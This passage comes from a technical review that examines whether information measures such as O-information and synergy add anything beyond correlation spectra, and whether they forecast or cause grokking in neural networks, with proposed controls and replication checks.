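Plain pairwise correlations also change during training. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) tracked the Frobenius norm of the correlation matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) in a three-layer network that learned MNIST in the ordinary way. For n neurons, the participation ratio of this matrix is n² divided by the squared norm, so the two always move in opposite directions.

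Neurons became widely correlated within about 100 updates. The correlated group then became smaller and more compact over the next 200,000 updates. The early peak in correlation was weaker in larger networks.

A Gaussian O-information is computed from these same correlations, so it could also rise and fall in a network that never groks. An early peak in synergy is therefore weak evidence of something specific to grokking, unless ordinary training runs lack that peak.

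### What the eigenvalues leave out

The O-information still depends on more than the eigenvalues. In the table below, the first two sets of correlations have the same eigenvalues, as do the last two, apart from rounding.

| Three correlations | Eigenvalues | Share of each neuron's variance that the others predict | O-information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 65%, 47%, 47% | −0.085 |
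| 0.7, 0.478, 0.108 | 1.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 65%, 56%, 33% | −0.064 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.95, 0.80, 0.25 | 60%, 40%, 40% | −0.012 |
| 0.754, 0.309, 0.309 | 1.95, 0.80, 0.25 | 58%, 58%, 11% | +0.043 |

The first two systems both have an effective rank of 2.3 and a participation ratio of 2.0, yet their O-information differs by a quarter. In the last two, the O-information even has opposite signs. In the third system, one neuron depends on two others that have little in common. In the fourth, two neurons largely repeat each other and the third is barely related to them. The O-information depends on how the correlation is spread over individual neurons.

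A sceptic could reply that the shares in the third column show this more clearly. They come from ordinary linear regression, and readers can immediately see which neurons are involved.

The O-information also does not change when one neuron's activations are rescaled, unlike the spectral entropy that Truong and colleagues computed from a covariance matrix. Suppose three neurons are independent and have equal variance, and one neuron's activations are then multiplied by ten. Normalized spectral entropy falls from 1 to 0.10, but the O-information stays at zero because the neurons are still independent.

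Whether the extra detail is useful depends on whether individual neurons are the right units to analyze. There is some reason to think they are in a ReLU layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. But Mehendale and Chopra found that feedforward networks trained from different seeds had learned nearly the same hidden representation in different orientations. After they rotated one network's hidden activations to match another's, the second network's readout identified the answer from them with 96% accuracy, compared with 1% without the rotation.

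Rotating a representation leaves the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix unchanged, but it can change the O-information between neurons. Networks that have learned the same solution could therefore have different amounts of synergy. Differences in synergy between seeds might reflect the orientation of the representation more than how well it generalizes.

### Synergy and shape

The measures would add more if they captured structure that no correlation matrix contains. The Gaussian copula cannot detect such structure, even in XOR. In *The topology of synergy*, Varley, Mediano and colleagues (2025) used an estimator that can. They drew 10,000 random points from each of several three-dimensional shapes, treated the three coordinates as variables and estimated the O-information from the distances between neighboring points. They then rotated each shape to line up with its main directions of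 variation and estimated the O-information again.

| Shape | O-information (nats) | After rotation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | +7.70 | 0 |
| Flat plane | −2.82 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Solid ball | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Hollow ring (torus) | −1.55 | −1.10 |
| Solid ring | −0.32 | −0.06 |
| Trefoil knot | +3.25 | +1.89 |

The most useful comparison is between the hollow sphere and the solid ball. In both, the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, so spectral entropy, participation ratio and the Gaussian O-information are the same for the two shapes. The nearest-neighbor estimate differs because the sphere has an empty interior, so any two coordinates of a point on its surface leave only two possible values for the third.

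The line and the plane show the opposite problem. Their redundancy and synergy come entirely from their orientation and disappear when one rotates them.

Varley and colleagues then looked for cavities in brain recordings from one person, using the activity of three regions at a time as coordinates. Triplets with lower O-information, relative to their total dependence, tended to have more cavities and longer-lasting ones. But rotation changed some of the other relationships. Higher total correlation was associated with fewer cavities before rotation and slightly more after it.

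This does not mean that synergy should appear when a network groks modular addition. The known solution represents numbers as angles, which form loops. Truong describes a study by Tang and colleagues in which loops in the embedding became much more prominent when the network generalized. A loop is a closed curve, and the closed curves Varley and colleagues tested, including the trefoil knot, were redundant.

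The choice of estimator can reverse the sign of the O-information for such a representation. Suppose an angle stands for the answer modulo 97, and three neurons output its cosine at phases 120 degrees apart. Each neuron alone narrows the answer to about two possibilities, so its output has about 5.6 bits of entropy, compared with 6.6 for the answer. Any two neurons together determine the answer. The O-information is therefore roughly 6.6 + 3 × 5.6 − 3 × 6.6 = +3.6 bits, which indicates strong redundancy. After the copula transformation, each pair of neurons has a correlation of about −0.4, and the Gaussian estimate is about −0.3 bits, which would indicate synergy.

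### Testing both kinds of measure on the same runs

No study found for this report computes both the O-information between neurons and these geometric statistics on the same grokking runs. The comparisons above therefore mix different networks, accuracy thresholds and training lengths.

A direct test could use the two kinds of network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, with about 30 seeds each and some runs that memorize but never grok. Training would have to run until all the measures level off. At each checkpoint, researchers would record one set of activations from one hidden layer, leaving out neurons whose output never changes. They would then compute spectral entropy, participation ratio, the average squared correlation and the O-information in its original units, all from the same activations.

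Researchers could then generate many random correlation matrices with the same eigenvalues as the real one and compute the O-information of each. If the real value usually fell within the range of the random ones, the sceptic would be right that the Gaussian O-information adds little to the eigenvalues. If it fell outside that range only in networks that grok, the way correlations are shared among neurons would tell us something about grokking that the eigenvalues don't.

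A second check would be to estimate test accuracy from the geometric statistics alone, then add the O-information and test whether the estimates improve on held-out seeds. The geometric statistics here should include the shares of variance from the regression, because they contain most of what the O-information adds.

Neither check would detect structure beyond pairwise correlations. To detect it, researchers would have to choose a few small groups of neurons in advance and compare the Gaussian estimate with a nearest-neighbor or learned one. Neurons that follow the same frequency would be a good first choice because, based on the cosine example, the two estimates should disagree there.

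## Whether the measures forecast grokking, and whether synergy causes it

A measure that mostly repeats simpler statistics could still be useful if it reliably predicted grokking. Researchers have proposed two rules for predicting grokking from information measures taken early in training.

### An early peak in synergy

Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy indicates that a network will grok later. They varied the size of the starting weights and also compared networks trained with weight decays of 0.1, 2, 10 and 50. The last value is uncertain, because a figure caption gives it as 50 and the text gives it as 5.

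These are very different training conditions. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no error gradient to counteract the shrinking, the weights would halve in about 6,900 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, and in 14 steps at a weight decay of 50.

Weight decay affects both the early activations and the chance of grokking. A peak that appears only at some weight decays may therefore add no information beyond the weight decay itself, which the researcher chose before training. A better test would train many networks with identical settings but different seeds. A useful warning sign would have to distinguish between networks like Manir and Rupa's, which differed only in their seeds but had plateaus of very different lengths.

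Four weight decays are also too few to establish a rule. If two of them led to grokking, a peak unrelated to grokking that appeared at two of the four would fall on those same two by chance one time in six. More seeds at the same weight decays would make each curve more reliable, but would not add settings to test the rule on.

Rules based on a few runs may be unreliable. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, using several seeds for every result, and found that three explanations that had seemed convincing from a single seed were wrong.

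### The effect of noise before memorization

Tan and Huang propose a rule for the period before training accuracy reaches 100%. They compute the matrix mutual information between the first layer and the output twice, once with noise added to the inputs and once without, and take the size of the difference:

D = |I(noisy inputs) − I(clean inputs)|

They do the same with the matrix entropy of the output. They hypothesize that a network will grok if these differences are very small, or fall sharply, before it has fitted its training data.

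The evidence comes from the two setups in which Tan and Huang studied information between layers. On MNIST, both differences were very small throughout training. On modular addition, both declined steadily for part of training. Each half of the rule is therefore based on one setup. Both setups grok, and Tan and Huang show no network that memorizes its training data without generalizing later, so we don't know how often the rule would give a false alarm. They also don't define "very small".

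Their theoretical argument is that a network whose output barely changes under noise must have small differences. For the order-2 version of matrix entropy, they prove that the difference is at most

8 Σ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖

where zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the outputs for input i without and with noise, scaled to length 1. This bound is very loose. Tan and Huang used batches of 200 images on MNIST, for which the entropy cannot exceed ln 200, or 5.3 nats. The bound falls below that only if noise moves the average output by less than about 0.003.

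Robust networks have small differences, but networks that have learned nothing can have them too. For example, a network that gives the same output for every input has an output entropy of zero with or without noise, so both differences are zero and it satisfies the rule perfectly.

*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* reports a third possible warning sign, a small peak in O-information one sweep before the main jump. But the peak appeared in both classifiers, including the one that overfitted, so it cannot distinguish generalization from overfitting.

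### A controlled test of a warning sign

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, tested a different progress measure much more thoroughly. It measures how far hidden neurons agree on one frequency, and is not an information measure, but the same tests apply to any proposed warning sign. The calculation works like this:

1. Average each neuron's activation over all inputs that have the same answer. This gives the neuron a profile with one value per answer.
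2. Split the profile into waves of different frequencies and find the strongest.
3. Find the share m of neurons that have the most popular frequency as their strongest.
4. With r possible frequencies, compute (m − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r). The score is 1 if all neurons agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce.

Multiplication modulo 97 has 48 possible frequencies. If 60% of the neurons share one, the score is 0.59. For tasks that combine other objects, such as permutations, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies.

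Sivasankar trained 20 two-layer transformers on each of nine tasks, and 179 of the 180 networks grokked. A network counted as synchronized once its score had stayed at 0.5 or higher for 500 steps. Three further results show that synchronization is not a good warning sign of grokking, even though it came first in most runs.

In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorized its training data first. In every task, memorization also preceded grokking by more, on average, than synchronization did. Anything that changes while a network is fitting its training data will come before grokking, so a lead alone proves very little.

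The time of synchronization was also a poor predictor of the time of grokking. The rank correlation between them was 0.18 across all nine tasks, where 1 would mean that networks that synchronized earlier always grokked earlier. On multiplication modulo 59, the standard deviation across seeds was 613 steps for the grokking step and 1,356 steps for the gap between synchronization and grokking. Adding the average gap to the synchronization step would therefore give errors more than twice as large as always predicting the average grokking step. The gap varied more than the grokking step in eight of the nine tasks.

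Finally, untrained networks scored far above random noise. For multiplication modulo 97, 95% of pure-noise profiles scored below 0.023, but the average untrained network scored 0.129. Anyone who used noise as the baseline would find significant agreement in networks that had learned nothing. Sivasankar instead used 200 untrained networks as the baseline for each task.

Because of these checks, Sivasankar withdrew the main claims of an earlier version, which had described synchronization as a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the mechanism. The experiment behind the causal claim had changed weight decay after synchronization but had never changed synchronization itself. The significance test was also broken, because shuffling the data left the score unchanged apart from rounding errors.

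### Where information measures have an advantage

Sivasankar's study also found that the score depends on the order in which one lists the answers, a problem that information measures largely avoid. For multiplication, the natural order is by powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, 5. This order turns multiplication into addition, and the waves then fit the network's solution.

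With the answers in this order, 17 of the 20 networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 synchronized before they grokked, but only one did with the same activations and the answers in numerical order. A researcher who did not know the right order could easily conclude that nothing had formed during the plateau.

Relabeling the answers does not change mutual information, and the O-information between neurons does not use the answers. Both could therefore be useful on tasks whose structure nobody understands yet, though they would still have to pass the other checks.

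### Which checks the information measures have passed

The measures have so far passed none of these checks, mainly because nobody has run them. Neither Clauw and colleagues nor Tan and Huang has shown that their early signal is more than a by-product of memorization. This is a particular concern for Tan and Huang's rule, which is based only on the period when the network is fitting its training data. An early synergy peak could have a similar origin, since Liu and Wang saw an early peak in correlations between neurons in a network that learned in the ordinary way.

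Neither study reports how closely the timing of its signal correlates with the timing of grokking across seeds. Clauw and colleagues used only five seeds. With five, even a rank correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of 0.08, so only identical rankings would be significant at the usual 5% level.

There is also no baseline from untrained networks. A search for the most synergistic group of clusters will find some group in any network, so a large set of untrained networks is needed to show how synergistic that group usually is without training. The published curves can't be compared with such a baseline because Clauw and colleagues rescaled them.

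Sivasankar recommends judging a forecast by its error on held-out runs, meaning runs not used to design it, and suggests that a good forecast would also have to track how fast the memorized solution decays. No study of information between neurons or layers has reported a forecast's error on held-out runs for grokking.

Some other measures give numerical forecasts. Truong and colleagues estimate the time left until grokking from the gap between the current spectral entropy and a threshold. They report that their forecasts have an average error of 4.1% and come an average of 12,370 steps before grokking. The threshold comes from networks that had already grokked, so someone with a new task would first have to train several networks to completion.

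*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a measure of how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. On SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into actions, this measure spiked before grokking in all 11 runs where the researchers could date both events. They fitted the lead in steps as

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

with an R² of 0.99. This looks like an excellent forecast, but the lead is the grokking step minus the step of the spike. If the spike always comes early, the lead is nearly the same number as the grokking step, and the two are bound to be closely related.

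The results at different learning rates suggest that the timing of the spike gives little information about when a network will grok. In the fastest setting, the spike came around step 800 and networks grokked around step 1,700. In the slowest, the spike came around step 3,000 and networks grokked around step 115,000. Grokking came almost 70 times later in the slowest setting, but the spike came less than four times later. For the slowest networks, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the spike before the start of training.

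### Retraining the synergistic neurons

Even a good forecast would not show that synergy causes grokking. Riedl and Rosas distinguish several levels of evidence about synergy: detecting it, locating it, identifying it as a cause, controlling it and using it to predict. The synergy curves from the 2024 study belong to the first level, detection. Clauw and colleagues tried to go further by testing whether the synergistic neurons could generalize on their own.

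Clauw and colleagues extracted the most synergistic sub-network and retrained it on its own. For comparison, they retrained the inverse network, made up of the remaining neurons. The results favored the synergistic sub-network, but they acknowledge that the contrast is small in some models. The sentence in the paper about the inverse network at a weight decay of 0.1 is incomplete. They leave a causal test to future work, although their abstract attributes grokking to synergistic interactions.

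The inverse network is a weak control because it can differ from the synergistic network in size. Suppose the most synergistic group contains seven of the ten clusters and each cluster has 25 neurons. The synergistic network then has 175 neurons and the inverse network has 75, and the larger network might generalize more easily regardless of which neurons it contains.

A fairer comparison would use random groups with the same number of neurons. The network is so small that this would take little compute. Researchers could retrain all 120 possible groups of seven clusters out of ten and see where the most synergistic one ranks. They could also check whether groups with lower O-information generalize sooner across all 120, which would use much more of the data than a single comparison. If the clusters differ in size, the analysis would also have to account for the number of neurons. Clauw and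 colleagues already used randomly chosen neurons as a control in their 2022 study of handwritten digits.

A comparison with random groups would still not rule out other explanations. For example, the synergistic neurons might have larger weights, which might matter more than their synergy.

### Sub-networks chosen by weight size

This alternative is plausible because choosing connections by weight size alone can almost eliminate the delay. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add modulo 67. After it had generalized, they removed the 60% of connections with the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The pruned network generalized at almost the same time as it fitted its training data. Pruning similarly shortened the delay with a transformer and on other tasks, including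 parity.

Removing more connections made the network take longer to fit its training data but shortened the delay between fitting and generalizing, so the shorter delay did not simply reflect faster learning overall. The ratio of the two times was lowest with 70% of the connections removed. At 90%, the network could no longer generalize.

Minegishi and colleagues then tested two simpler explanations for why the sub-network generalized sooner. One was that it started with smaller total weights, so they gave a full network starting weights of the same overall size. The other was that it had fewer connections, so they used other pruning methods to make networks with equally few. Neither change made the network generalize sooner. They conclude that the speedup depends on which connections remain. The sub-network test for synergy lacks controls like these.

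Minegishi and colleagues also found that the result depends on when the sub-network is chosen. Sub-networks chosen before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet generalized, did not generalize fully, but later ones did, and with less delay. The connections chosen from a trained network reflect what it has learned, so the sub-network contains information about the finished solution. Its quick generalization shows that these connections are useful, but not what led the original network to find them.

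Choosing the neurons during the plateau would be a better test of whether synergy has a causal role. If a synergistic group chosen then generalized sooner than equally large groups chosen at random or by weight size, synergy would have identified something useful before the network generalized. Choosing the neurons at the grokking step would be less informative, since Truong found that a network's effective rank can keep changing long afterwards.

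### Changing a measured quantity during training

A more direct approach is to change the quantity during training. Truong and colleagues did this for spectral entropy by mixing the network's representations so that the entropy could not fall as usual. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average. Mixing could also have changed the size of the weights, so they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match their size in normal training. The delay grew to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks still grokked.

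They conclude that the fall in entropy is the main cause of generalization. The control rules out weight size as the explanation, but mixing may disrupt the representation in other ways. Testing an equally disruptive change that leaves entropy unchanged would help separate these effects.

Tan and Huang intervened on robustness by adding noise to the inputs during training, with more noise while training accuracy was low. Networks generalized sooner on both MNIST and modular addition. On modular addition, they also checked how often a network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. With ordinary training, the network did not learn that the two are equal, even on the training data, until it grokked. With noise, it learned this as soon as it had fitted the training data.

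They then replaced the noise with a penalty for giving different outputs for a + b and b + a, which sped up generalization even more. Much of the benefit of noise on this task may therefore come from making the network's outputs less dependent on the order of the inputs. Neither experiment isolates the effect of mutual information between layers, which could change because the network has learned a better solution.

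No one has run a comparable experiment on synergy between neurons in a grokking network. Riedl and Rosas propose penalizing O-information, which would be such an experiment, but they have not tried it.

### Synergistic heads in language models

Stronger experimental evidence that synergistic parts matter comes from language models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off attention heads one after another in several models, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. The probabilities changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. In a model made up of specialized modules called experts, they did the same with the experts and got a similar result.

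A separate experiment compared synergistic and redundant heads by adding random noise to their weights instead of removing the heads. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than noise in randomly chosen heads did. Noise in the most redundant heads had the smallest effect.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a small math model by updating only half of its attention heads. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half produced higher accuracy than training the most redundant half or a random half, over five runs each. With supervised training on worked solutions, it made no difference which half they trained. They connect this to earlier findings that reinforcement learning encourages generalization and supervised training encourages memorization.

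The position of the heads may explain part of these results. Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, where damage might be especially harmful for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would test this, but the random groups came from the whole model.

Even if synergy is the right explanation, these experiments use models that can already generalize. They show which parts a trained model relies on, but not what causes grokking, the change from memorizing to generalizing. A part can be essential to the finished network without having triggered that change.

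The researchers followed one language model, Pythia-1B, through its original training. Synergy gradually became concentrated in the middle layers, having shown no such pattern at first. But this was an ordinary training run, with no long plateau between fitting the data and generalizing. The researchers did not change synergy during the run, and they leave open whether targeting synergistic parts of the model would speed up learning from the start.

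### Whether anyone has repeated the results

No independent group appears to have repeated the synergy results of Clauw and colleagues or the predictions of Tan and Huang. The synergy study appeared at a workshop in 2024. In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas cited it as partial support for a conjecture but cited no replication.

The tensor network study is the closest follow-up because it also applies the O-information to learning over time. However, it shares an author, Sebastiano Stramaglia, with the original study and uses a different kind of model, so it is neither independent nor a repeat. De Mello Koch and Ghosh are a separate group, but they track a different information measure, so their results cannot confirm either rule.

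The network in the synergy study is small enough that repeating the experiment would take little compute. Anyone repeating it would first have to settle details that are unclear in the paper, such as the exact weight decays and the clustering procedure.
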